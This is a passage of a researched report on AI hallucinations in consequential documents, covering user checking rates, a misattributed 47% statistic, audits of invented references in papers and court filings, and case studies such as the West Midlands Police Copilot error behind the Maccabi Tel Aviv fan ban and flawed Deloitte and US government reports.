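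The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison, but it has its own weaknesses. Pew collected the summaries by running the searches again in April, so some users may have seen different text. It also recorded at most three source links per summary and would have missed clicks on any others. But even if Pew missed two clicks for every one it counted, the share would be only 3%. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, participants at least hovered over a citation for 9.8% of the answers that had citations, but hovering takes less effort than opening a page.

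Not opening a source isn't necessarily careless. Many searches are about trivial things, and some people can judge the answer from what they already know or check it with another search. Pew did not assess whether the summaries were correct, so its data can't show how many people left with a wrong fact. The data do show that links under an answer are no evidence that readers opened them.

Chatbot conversations provide a little more evidence, because users sometimes question an answer in writing. For its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) had a language model classify 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. In 12.3% of them, Claude produced an *artifact*, such as a document, a piece of code or an app. Users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in these conversations than in the others, and 3.1 points less likely to question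 Claude's reasoning.

One possible explanation is that people examine a text less closely when it looks finished, which would be worrying because board papers look finished. But Anthropic also suggests that facts may matter less in many of these tasks, such as designing a screen for an app, and that users may check elsewhere by running the code or showing the draft to a colleague. Researchers can't rule out any of these explanations from the logs, which cover only the chats.

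Anthropic also found that users were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning when they refined its work over several turns as when they didn't. It therefore recommends staying in the conversation. However, the classifier recorded only whether a behaviour occurred, and users have more chances to question Claude in a longer conversation.

### Where does the 47% come from?

Many articles about AI in business state that 47% of business users of AI have made a major decision based on hallucinated content. Spivack (2025) gave an early version of this figure on 24 May, writing in *The Hidden Cost Crisis* that 47% of enterprise AI users admitted to at least one major business decision "based on potentially inaccurate AI-generated content". Spivack, who wrote under the name of the company Mindcorp.ai, used the figure to argue that businesses need automated fact-checking.

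The article attributes its figure to a Deloitte survey called "Enterprise AI Decision-Making Risks: Global Executive Survey Results", but gives no link, question wording or number of respondents. Searches for the survey found other articles with the same figure, but no primary source that gives the question and sample. One may still exist, perhaps in a report for clients or under a different title.

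Deloitte's *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* surveyed 2,773 business leaders between July and September 2024. The dates would fit, but the title doesn't match. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), which surveyed more than 3,200 leaders, came out too late to be Spivack's source.

The claim has also become stronger as others repeated it. Spivack's wording, "potentially inaccurate", covers any AI answer that nobody has checked, so it would include a manager who relied on a correct answer and made a good decision. Appinventiv, a software company, writes that the decisions were "based on hallucinated content", which means the content was false. Respondents could answer a question worded that way only if they had later discovered the error.

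Roaming Pigs' *AI Hallucinations in the Enterprise* is also inconsistent about who made the decisions. In its opening line, 47% of enterprises made major decisions based on fabricated content, but in its description, 47% of enterprise users did. Both could be right only by coincidence. If 47% of users had made such a decision and were spread randomly among companies, a company with ten users would have a 99.8% chance of employing at least one of them.

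Appinventiv also credits the figure to a different source, citing a 2026 dataset from AllAboutAI, a website with pages of AI statistics, instead of Deloitte. This is probably one number credited to two sources, but a reader who finds both versions might conclude that two organizations measured the same thing and got the same result. Spivack's article cites a 2025 AllAboutAI report for several neighbouring figures, so Spivack may have got the 47% from that website too.

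Someone looking for support for the 47% could easily mistake NP Digital's 47.1% for the same figure. NP Digital's figure has a known sample, but it is the share of marketers who often encounter AI errors, and it appeared more than eight months after Spivack's article.

None of this is evidence that an AI invented the number. A person could have misremembered a real survey, copied a figure from the wrong line or made it up. People could also have made the later changes without AI. Writers have always shortened and sharpened claims, and each could reasonably assume that someone earlier had seen the survey.

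People also misquote figures that have a public source. Leodex's *KPMG* turns the 56% of employees who reported mistakes due to AI into 56% who "made costly mistakes by relying on unverified AI outputs". Gillespie and colleagues didn't ask about cost, and they asked about unchecked output in a separate question. Since 66% had relied on unchecked output and 56% had made mistakes, as few as 22% may have done both, and even their mistakes may not have come from unchecked output.

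A headline changed a finding from Anthropic's report in a similar way. Anthropic found that users were 3.1 percentage points less likely to question Claude's reasoning when Claude produced an artifact. If users questioned it in 20% of other conversations, for example, they would do so in 16.9% of conversations with artifacts. ThePrint's headline, *Only 3.1% of AI users question the codes, documents produced by AI*, presents the difference as the whole share. In this case a reader can find the mistake in a minute, because the correct figure is in the introduction to Anthropic's report.

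## Counts of invented references in published papers and court records

Anyone can read published papers and court decisions, so researchers can check them for errors directly instead of asking people what they noticed. Most counts cover references, because a program can look up their titles.

### Separating invention from ordinary error

The largest count is the audit of 111 million references by Zhao and colleagues. A title that a program can't find isn't necessarily invented. It may belong to a news article or a book that the catalogues omit, or the program may have misread it. Zhao and colleagues therefore narrowed down the unmatched references in four steps:

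1. They extracted the title from each reference and searched for it in an index built from two large catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This left 4.9% of references unmatched.
2. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed entries that were probably not academic works, which left 2.33%.
3. They extracted the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeated the search. This left 1.54%.
4. They looked up the rest in Google Scholar. A reference passed if the search returned a clear match or showed that several papers had cited a work with that title.

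Some real works still had no match. But the share of references without a match was fairly stable from 2020 until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so Zhao and colleagues treat that share as the rate of ordinary mismatches and count only the excess as hallucinated. For example, if 10 references in 1,000 had no match in 2021 and 14 in 1,000 had none in 2025, the estimate for 2025 is 4 hallucinated references in 1,000. The method doesn't identify which of the 14 were invented.

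Subtracting a baseline protects the estimate from faults that stay constant over time, which can be very large. The first version of İlter's audit of 50 survey papers reported that 17.0% of citations could not be traced. The second version, which used the papers' source files, found that 0.14% were fabricated. The original program had read PDF files, in which a lost space can break an identifier and a piece of a table can look like a reference. None of the 939 citations it had classed as untraceable was fabricated. The program had also extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

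Zhao and colleagues also had to read many references from PDFs, but the same was true for papers from 2021, so the subtraction should remove most of the resulting errors. It would fail if ordinary mismatches became more common after 2022, for instance because authors began to cite more material that catalogues don't cover. The link with AI use suggests that this isn't the main explanation. Fields on arXiv whose abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing also have more hallucinated references (a correlation of 0.44), as do individual papers with more of these signs.

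Other features of the method make the estimate too low. The method checks only titles, so it misses references that pair a real title with invented authors. An invented title can also pass the fourth step once several papers have cited it.

### Rates by archive

The data end in August 2025. These are the estimates for that month:

| Archive | Contents | Hallucinated share of references | Number that month |
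|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | preprints in mathematics, physics and computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | preprints in biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | working papers in social science, law and the humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | peer-reviewed journal articles | 0.27% | 8,140 |

(Zhao and colleagues examined a 10% sample of PubMed Central. The number in the last row is for the whole archive.)

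If the trends continued through the end of 2025, the four archives gained 146,932 hallucinated references that year. SSRN has by far the highest rate, but almost two thirds of August's total comes from PubMed Central, where the articles have passed peer review.

The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest the delay may reflect the later arrival of AI tools that search the web and add citations automatically. They did not test this, and the time needed to write and submit a paper could also explain part of the delay.

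Most affected papers contain only a few unmatched references. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. On SSRN, the increases were 7.4 and 2.0 points, so papers with mostly unmatched references are a substantial part of the problem there.

Inexperienced authors are more likely to include invented references. On arXiv, last authors on affected papers had published 62% fewer papers by 2022 than last authors on comparable papers, and 32% had published none. Small teams also had higher rates of invented references than large ones. This may be because people who know a field less well are less likely to recognise a fake title, but newcomers may also use AI more.

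When an invented reference names real people as authors, they tend to be prominent. They had published 69% more papers than authors named in comparable real references. A researcher who knows the leading names in a field may therefore find such a reference more convincing.

### From preprint to search engine

Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in these manuscripts were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Moderation still let through 78.8% of hallucinated references. If these figures describe the same period, the rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all references and 21% of the hallucinated ones, so moderation did better than chance at stopping them.

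Most hallucinated references also survive a journal's editing and peer review; 85.3% did in the bioRxiv preprints that Zhao and colleagues traced. Choosing a more prestigious journal gives readers little protection. In PubMed Central, rates were clearly lower in the highest-impact tenth of journals and clearly higher in the lowest tenth, but in between they varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

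An invented reference in a published paper can get its own entry in Google Scholar, which lists cited works even if it has no copy of them. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. *HalluCitation Matters* gives the example of "Distraction-based attack prompts", a paper that supposedly appeared at a 2024 conference. The paper doesn't exist, but it has a Google Scholar entry and at least two papers cite it. An author who looks it up there will find apparent confirmation and may copy the reference without ever using a chatbot.

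Someone can even supply a paper to match an invented reference. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) traces one cited title to an unfinished text with empty figures on ResearchGate, a website where researchers share their work. The text was uploaded on the day of the submission deadline for the conference paper that cited it.

Court decisions also record invented citations, because a judge who criticises an invented case usually has to name it. According to UNC Law Library, the legal database Lexis was introducing a notice on such decisions in June 2026 to warn readers that some citations are unverifiable.

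### Audits of computer science conferences

Smaller audits can check each suspicious reference by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* covers 17,842 papers from ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, three leading conferences on language technology. A program flagged references to arXiv or to conferences in the field when it found no similar title, and the researchers then searched for each one. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar procedure to 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security venues. Bienz and colleagues compared the 2021 and 2025 proceedings of four supercomputing conferences. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) uses data from GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection. GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the AI conference NeurIPS in 2025 and found 100 hallucinated citations in 53 of them.

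| Audit | Papers affected, earlier period | Papers affected, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *HalluCitation Matters* | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.89% (2020–2024) | 1.61% |
| Bienz and colleagues | 0% (2021) | 3.7% |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | not examined | 1.1% |

All three comparisons show an increase, but its size depends on what the researchers counted. Bienz and colleagues included substantially reworded titles of real papers. *HalluCitation Matters* includes references that resemble a real paper but get at least two key details wrong, such as the authors and the venue. Some of the errors in both audits are therefore corrupted references rather than pure inventions. Xu and colleagues looked only at titles.

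The proportional increase also depends on the starting point. The share of affected papers rose about ninefold in *HalluCitation Matters* and less than twofold in the audit by Xu and colleagues, mainly because Xu's earlier figure was already three times as high. The rises in percentage points, 2.3 and 0.7, differ much less, though still considerably.

*Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, also found an increase, from three hallucinated references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's main American symposium to 17 in the 2026 proceedings. These counts are small enough that one careless author can change the trend. A single paper at another conference in the audit contained seven hallucinated references.

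Manual checking makes these counts more reliable than a program's flags alone. *HalluCitation Matters* found a hallucinated reference in only 295 of the 2,950 flagged papers. Xu and colleagues confirmed 739 of 2,530 flagged references, which took 16 people about a month. In a survey by the same team, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

Programs also miss some of the fakes. In İlter's recount, the automatic search classed only five of the 13 fabrications as missing or mismatched. The other eight had titles close enough to real ones to count as partial matches.

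### What people got wrong before chatbots

None of these counts can show that a chatbot wrote a particular reference, so they need to be compared with the error rate in references written by people. Errors in references predate chatbots. Xu and colleagues cite early studies that found wrong names, years and page numbers, and even sources that did not exist. They also cite an estimate by Simkin and Roychowdhury that authors copy a substantial share of citations from other papers without consulting the original, which lets a single mistake spread.

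However, *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* suggests that people rarely invent references outright, and its authors know of no reported case. Both claims can be true if most untraceable references that predate chatbots were citations of real works that got garbled in copying.

The supercomputing audit fits this explanation. Bienz and colleagues found misspelled names, missing authors and extra authors in both the 2021 and 2025 proceedings. But references with mostly wrong authors appeared only in 2025, when there were 46 in 15 papers. A misspelled name is therefore weak evidence of AI use, while a real title with mostly wrong authors is much stronger.

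Even that doesn't show who or what invented a reference, since an author can copy a fake one from a database. All four conferences required authors to disclose any use of generative AI, and nobody had disclosed using it for citations. One paper contained a web address with a tag that ChatGPT adds to its links, although its authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammar.

People and models also make different mistakes in ordinary prose. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (Iwamoto, Omura and Ishihara, 2026) sorts 234 corrections that the Japanese newspaper Nikkei published between 2020 and 2023. The corrections fixed 121 wrong words (including names), 79 wrong numbers and dates, 30 wrong phrases and four grammatical errors.

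They then applied the same categories to 620 hallucinated answers from two test collections. Three kinds of error that made up 49 of the newspaper's 234 corrections appeared only once among the models' answers:

| Error | Example | Newspaper corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong character with the same pronunciation | two ways of writing the surname Honda | 23 |
| Wrong number of digits | 2 tons instead of 20,000 | 15 |
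| Wrong unit or period | per barrel instead of per gallon | 11 |

When a model got a number wrong, it usually gave one with the same number of digits. When it got a name wrong, it often gave one of the same type, such as a different former prime minister. People make these mistakes too, but they also get the scale wrong, which a reader with a rough idea of the right answer can catch. Someone who knows that a factory makes thousands of tons will question a report of 2 tons, but not one of 23,000.

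The comparison is indirect. A newspaper corrects only the errors that someone notices, and errors of scale are easy to notice, so they may be overrepresented among corrections. The models' errors came from short answers to questions, and those in one collection were deliberately induced. A better study would have people and models write the same articles, then check every detail in both.

### Charlotin's database of court decisions

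Nobody has audited court filings on the scale of Zhao's study. The main record is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started in spring 2025. It includes decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on material hallucinated by AI. An opponent's allegation usually isn't enough, though Charlotin also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, and describes this as a judgment call.

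The database contained 149 cases in June 2025 (eDiscovery Today, 2025) and 712 in December, when five or six new ones were arriving each day (Ochsner, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*). Charlotin's own page listed 1,455 on 17 May 2026 and 2,184 on 10 October. By 23 November the total was 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

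The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better models and tools, which is plausible given how much models have improved on tests. Bienz and colleagues could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce a completely fabricated citation, although it still gave wrong authors and invalid identifiers.

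But some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin finds more decisions. The four quarterly figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from before 2026. In December 2025 the database contained only 712, so Charlotin must have found about 230 of those older cases later. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. Decisions also come months after the filings they discuss, so even a real decline would reflect how lawyers worked in early 2026 more than how they work now.

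### Who files, and what courts do about it

Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's download file on 12 October 2026. Of 1,492 entries from the United States, 885 (59%) involved people who represented themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The rest involved people such as experts, prosecutors and a few judges. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

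Most of the lawyers work alone or in small firms. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn looked up the firms behind 114 American cases in October 2025. Half were solo practices and another 40% had between 2 and 25 lawyers. Small firms dominate the American legal profession, so these figures don't show that their lawyers are more likely to make these errors. Comparing the risks would require knowing how many filings each kind of firm makes with AI.

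The same problem affects comparisons between tools. Only 117 of the 587 lawyer entries identify the tool used. Of those, about 57 mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, and 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers. ChatGPT may lead the list only because more people use it. But the entries for legal products show that the errors Magesh and colleagues found in their tests also reach real courts.

Charlotin sorts the errors into fabricated material, false quotations, misrepresented sources and outdated law. A copy of the database from January 2026 lists 50 decisions from two weeks of that month. Of these, 47 involved fabricated cases or other fabricated legal material, 16 misrepresentation, 11 false quotations and two outdated law. (Many involved more than one kind.)

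An entry in the database isn't necessarily a sanction. Of the 50 decisions in January, 18 included a warning, and only four included a fine or an order to pay costs. For the 587 entries that involve American lawyers, Vaquill found the following:

| Outcome | Entries |
|---|---|
| Marked as a professional sanction | 116 (20%) |
| Payment of more than $1 | 158 (27%) |
| Payment of $5,000 or more | 69 (12%) |

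The median payment was $3,000. The largest was $110,204 in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon lawsuit in which the lawyers deleted fake cases from a filing but kept the legal claims that relied on them. The court called this a cover-up. These sums include opponents' legal costs as well as fines.

Courts often punish lawyers more for how they respond when fake citations are questioned than for the citations themselves. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that involved the invented *Varghese* decision, two lawyers first defended their fake citations and submitted copies of the decisions that ChatGPT had also written. They and their firm had to pay $5,000. A Colorado lawyer who blamed an intern for fake citations received a suspension of a year and a day, of which he served 90 days. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would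 probably have imposed less if she had been more forthcoming.

People without lawyers rarely pay large sums, but they can lose their cases. In one of the January decisions, a Texas court recommended permanently dismissing the claim of a self-represented plaintiff whose filing contained fabricated cases and false quotations.

### Why 2,334 cases are not a rate

An invented case enters the database only if an opponent or a judge looks it up, the judge discusses it in a written decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. Nobody knows how often each step happens, but if each happened half the time, the database would contain one in eight of the affected filings.

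Detection often depends on the opponent. In a New York foreclosure appeal described in NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage*, opposing counsel noticed that six cases in the opening brief did not exist. Later filings by the lawyer who submitted the brief brought the total to 23. An opponent without a lawyer or access to a legal database might have missed the first six. Lawyers who settle a case also have less reason to check each other's citations, and a settlement usually leaves no decision for Charlotin to list.

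Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides about 955 documented American cases involving AI hallucinations by the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023 and gets one in 41,000. Clio, which sells software to law firms, acknowledges that the real number is almost certainly higher because some errors escape detection. Many of the 40 million cases probably involved no AI, and many ended without anyone filing a legal argument that could contain a false citation. The figure therefore doesn't measure how likely an AI-assisted brief is to contain an invented case, or give a useful upper limit on that likelihood.

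Comparisons between countries have similar problems. The United States accounted for 68% of the entries in October, but Charlotin told Robert that coverage there is particularly strong because court information is easier to get. A British list by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 cases in October 2026 (Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). It includes suspected as well as confirmed cases, so its total isn't comparable with Charlotin's figure for any country.

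Charlotin does not think the numbers are large, "all things considered". That may be true of invented cases, but the database can't confirm it. To estimate a rate, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings, whether or not anyone had complained. They could then measure how much the database misses by counting how many of the faulty filings had led to a decision in it.

### Misused references and wrong figures

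Zhao's audit does not detect misused references, which Zhao and colleagues acknowledge are more common than invented ones. In the 2015 medical review mentioned earlier, 11.9% of quotations had major errors, more than 40 times the share of PubMed Central references that were hallucinated in August 2025.

Because the human rate is so high, an increase caused by AI would be hard to detect. AI seems to have raised the share of invented references in PubMed Central by 0.27 percentage points. If it raised the review's figure for all misreported quotations, 25.4%, by the same amount, researchers would need to check about 400,000 quotations from before chatbots and another 400,000 from after to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. They would have to read the source for each one. Zhao and colleagues could detect a change this small only because a program did the checking and few references were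 unmatched to begin with.

Charlotin's database includes some misrepresented cases, but probably only a small share of them. In all 16 of the January decisions that involved misrepresentation, the court had also found fabricated material or false quotations. The more likely explanation is that judges start reading the other cited cases when they can't find one, and have no such prompt when every case in a brief is real. A less likely one is that lawyers and litigants who misrepresent real cases usually invent others too.

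The court in *Fletcher v. Experian* observed that the problem now often involves false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If lawyers' mistakes shift from citing invented cases to misusing real ones, the number of entries in the database could fall while the number of misleading briefs stays the same.

Wrong figures in prose are even harder to count than invented references. If a paper gives 6% as the maximum fine under the data protection regulation but cites the regulation correctly, the reference matches and the count misses the error. A court filing with the same mistake enters Charlotin's database only if a judge notices it and connects it with AI. Newspapers publish some of their corrections, and a third of those in the Nikkei sample concerned a number or a date. Companies rarely publish corrections to board papers, so researchers have no comparable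 record for the figures that boards rely on.

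## Case reports: police, consultancies, governments and judges

Counting errors can show that false details got into documents, but not what people did because of them. A public inquiry can sometimes show this, because investigators interview the people involved and read their correspondence. One of the most detailed inquiries so far concerns a reference to a football match that never took place.

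### The match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham

On 16 October 2025, a safety advisory group in Birmingham advised the football club Aston Villa to give visiting supporters no tickets for its match against the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November. The group, which includes the local council, the police and others, was following a recommendation from West Midlands Police. The ban caused an outcry, and the prime minister called it the wrong decision. The group agreed to reconsider the ban on 24 October, and its chair asked the police to put the information behind their assessment in writing.

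According to the police's written report, Maccabi had last played in Britain on 9 November 2023, against West Ham United in the group stage of the Europa Conference League. That match never took place. West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos that evening, in a different competition. The false sentence reads like a true one, with a specific opponent, competition, round and date.

Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, examined the affair for the home secretary. *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) drew on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the group's meetings. Cooke described his views as preliminary.

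The police twice gave a wrong explanation of the error. On 1 December, Chief Constable Craig Guildford told MPs that it came from "social media scraping" and not from AI. On 6 January, he told them that it came from a Google search and that the force did not use AI. But someone else from the force told Cooke's inspectors that the match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford corrected his evidence in a letter on 12 January. In *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), the Home Affairs Committee accepted that nobody had told him about Copilot before he testified on 6 January, although others in the force knew by then.

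If a researcher had asked the force in December whether AI had caused the error, its most senior officer would have said no in good faith. The public record still doesn't include the query or Copilot's answer, so we can't tell whether Copilot invented the match or misread a web page it had found.

### Who should have checked

Anyone could have found the mistake in a minute by checking a list of West Ham's past matches. In August 2026, the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), announced that it was investigating a staff member who allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. It is also investigating the senior officer who led work on the report, for allegedly failing to ensure its accuracy, and Guildford, who may have overseen the report.

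The force's intelligence unit should have validated the material, but Cooke found that some of it never passed through the unit, and that the officer in charge of intelligence for the match took no part in preparing the report. The MPs also saw evidence that the use of Copilot was unauthorised and that staff did not at first tell Guildford about it. A senior officer who doesn't know that part of a report came from a chatbot has no special reason to check that part.

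The safety group was the last check. Its chair had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it", but the MPs concluded that the group did not challenge the police enough. Its members were reluctant to question a partner's expertise, although the most important events were on the public record.

### False claims about Amsterdam

Those events took place in November 2024, when Maccabi's supporters travelled to Amsterdam for a match against the Dutch club Ajax and serious disorder followed. The police report relied heavily on this disorder. Cooke compared its statements with Dutch official reports and with what Dutch police told his inspectors:

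| Statement in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| The Dutch deployed 5,000 officers | Dutch police gave the number as 1,200; the force's own records had about 2,000 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown by a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans committed serious assaults on Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one assault on one driver |
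| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |
| 500–600 fans targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, with no significant disorder outside the city centre |
| Over 200 fans had links to the Israeli army | The force merged several sources and stated the result as fact |

Cooke attributes none of these statements to AI, but the MPs concluded from confidential evidence that some of the key claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query. They did not identify all of those claims.

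At least one of the errors may be purely human. Dutch commanders told the inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers when they briefed the British police, but were referring to a match the Israeli national team played in Paris. If that is right, someone attached a real number to the wrong city. Guildford gave the MPs a different explanation, calling the figure a "professional assumption". A language model could easily attach a number to the wrong city too, so it is impossible to tell from the error alone whether a person or a model made it.

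All six statements make the disorder, or the Maccabi fans' part in it, look worse than it was. The claim about the river presented the victim as the attacker. Random errors would probably have made some things look better and others worse. Cooke attributes the pattern to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Officers who expected trouble from the fans would have had more reason to question a false report of calm from Copilot than a false report of violence, so the AI errors that went uncorrected may be a biased selection of those it made.

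### Did the errors cause the ban?

The order of events rules out some explanations:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October | Police brief the group orally, with one wrong statement about the number of flags burned in Amsterdam |
| 8 October | The police commander recommends a review of away supporters' attendance |
| 9 October | The group's chair asks for a clearer rationale |
| 10 October | The commander replies with a letter that contains false claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search |
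| 16 October | Police brief the group orally again, and the group advises a ban |
| 24 October | Police present the written report, with the invented match, for the fresh review |
| 6 November | The match takes place without away supporters |

The invented match can't have caused the advice of 16 October, because it entered the group's papers a week later. It could have affected the fresh review, after which the ban stayed in place. But the sentence about West Ham mentions no trouble at the supposed match, so removing it would hardly have weakened the case for a ban.

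It is harder to rule out that the AI-generated claims about Amsterdam influenced the ban. The chair received some of them before the ban, in reply to a request for better reasons. The police had at first planned for away supporters to attend, and the MPs found that the police's assessment of the events in Amsterdam was the "tipping point". Officers did not repeat the letter's false claims at the meeting on 16 October, but Cooke writes that the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they decided what to recommend.

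Some evidence also suggests that the police favoured a ban before they had much to support it. The commander's recommendation came two days before the letter. According to Jewish News' *West Midlands Police ‘fabricated evidence’ to ban Maccabi supporters*, leaked minutes suggest that the force's initial support rested on what one officer called "my professional judgment" and came "in the absence of intelligence". On 8 October, the national football policing unit told the Home Office that the working assumption was a match without away supporters. Neither Cooke nor the MPs give the date of the Copilot search, so we don't know whether it influenced the police's preference or only supplied arguments for it.

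The second possibility reverses the usual order, in which a wrong detail misleads a decision-maker. The MPs concluded that the safety group accepted the recommendation on so little evidence that it had to ask for more afterwards, and that the police selected evidence partly to justify the ban. People who look for support after making up their minds can include false details that did not influence their decision but can still stop others from reversing it.

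If the police had made no false claims, the group might still have advised a ban, because there had been real disorder in Amsterdam and the police had intelligence that some people in Birmingham wanted to "arm themselves" against Maccabi fans. Or it might have preferred a milder measure, such as separating visiting supporters from home fans and residents. The MPs couldn't rule out that political pressure contributed, and they thought a private intervention by the government might have changed the outcome. Given these other influences, nobody can say how much difference accurate information about Amsterdam would have made.

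Some accounts simplify what happened. The IOPC's August statement includes the allegation that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans", though the group had first advised the ban eight days earlier. This fits the dates only if "the decision" means keeping the ban after the fresh review. The headline of Harris (2026), *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*, presents AI as the cause of the police's campaign, but the MPs found only that AI had contributed false evidence. The Independent's wording in *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban may have been politically influenced, say MPs*, that a hallucination had helped police "to justify the ban", is closer to the evidence, provided readers understand that the invented match came after the original decision.

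### Consequences for the force

The false claims spread further after the ban. One officer told the inspectors that the force had based its main media messages on the written report. Senior officers also repeated inaccurate information from the Copilot query to the safety group and the MPs.

The home secretary said she had no confidence in Guildford, according to The Irish Times' *UK home secretary has ‘no confidence’ in police chief* (2026), and he retired that month. The Jewish Chronicle reported that his temporary successor suspended the use of Copilot "until further notice". The invented match did more damage in the aftermath than it could have done to the original decision, because it was the easiest error to prove and the denials that AI had produced it caused a separate scandal.

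The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026, under Cooke's successor, Michelle Skeer. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the inspectorate recommended that chief constables put robust quality checks around any intelligence product or risk assessment made with AI, and that members of safety groups declare where they have used it. The IOPC was still investigating five people at that time, three of them for possible gross misconduct, and stressed that an investigation doesn't necessarily lead to disciplinary proceedings.

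### Two Deloitte reports

Governments also pay consultants for advice, and officials may assume that a large firm has checked its report. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes two Deloitte reports that contained invented references.

The larger report, 526 pages long, advised the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador on its shortage of nurses and doctors. The province paid nearly C$1.6 million for it and published it in May 2025. That November, a local news outlet called The Independent found that it cited papers that did not exist, some of them to support conclusions about cost-effectiveness. The report named Gail Tomblin Murphy, a nursing researcher, as an author of one invented paper. She had worked with only three of her six supposed co-authors.

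Deloitte Canada replied that AI had not written the report, but that staff had "selectively used" it "to support a small number of research citations". The firm did not say in its reply which references came from AI. It promised to correct the citations and stood by its recommendations.

The other report, published in July 2025, cost the Australian government about US$290,000. It reviewed Australia's system for penalising people on unemployment benefits who don't meet their obligations. A researcher noticed that it cited non-existent papers and contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. The government then posted a revised version in which Deloitte disclosed that it had used a generative AI system, Azure OpenAI. The firm had to refund part of its fee. According to the revised version, the corrections did not affect the report's findings or recommendations.

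The two firms' replies leave open whether the conclusions have support other than the invented papers. A conclusion that relies on an invented paper may still be right, but someone has to show that it has other support. Suppose a report recommends a bonus that costs C$5 million, and each resignation it prevents saves C$100,000. The bonus pays for itself if it prevents at least 50 resignations. If an invented study puts the number prevented at 80 and two real studies put it at 60 and 70, the real studies are enough to support the recommendation. If the invented study was the only source for the number, the recommendation has no basis, even if the bonus would work.

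Deloitte could show whether the invented papers affected its recommendations by repeating each affected analysis without them and publishing the results. A general assurance from Deloitte is weak evidence, because the firm sold the report and has an obvious interest in the answer. It would be just as hasty to assume that the invented papers did affect the recommendations, since many references in the 526-page report support background statements that no recommendation depends on.

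It is also unclear whether either government did anything because of an invented source. A new government took office in Newfoundland and Labrador in October 2025 and had not publicly addressed the errors when Paoli wrote. These cases show that false references can get through a large firm's checks and into official advice, but not that they changed a policy.

### The US report on children's health

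In May 2025, a commission led by the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on chronic disease in children. Reporters at NOTUS, a news site in Washington, found that seven of the report's more than 500 references did not exist. One was a paper on adolescent anxiety attributed to Katherine Keyes, an epidemiologist who had not written it. Some researchers also told NOTUS that the report misdescribed their papers.

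Nobody in the government admitted using AI, but *The Washington Post* found that some of the web addresses in the references contained "oaicite", a marker associated with OpenAI's tools. This strongly suggests that someone used ChatGPT to find sources. It doesn't show who did, or whether a chatbot wrote any of the text.

The White House spokeswoman attributed the problem to "formatting issues". The government replaced the faulty references, and the health department maintained that the report's substance was unchanged. The commission released its strategy in September. Kennedy had campaigned on several of the report's themes for years, so citing seven real papers instead of the invented ones would probably not have changed the strategy much. As in Birmingham, the decision-makers seem to have formed their views before they had the evidence.

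### When a judge signs the error

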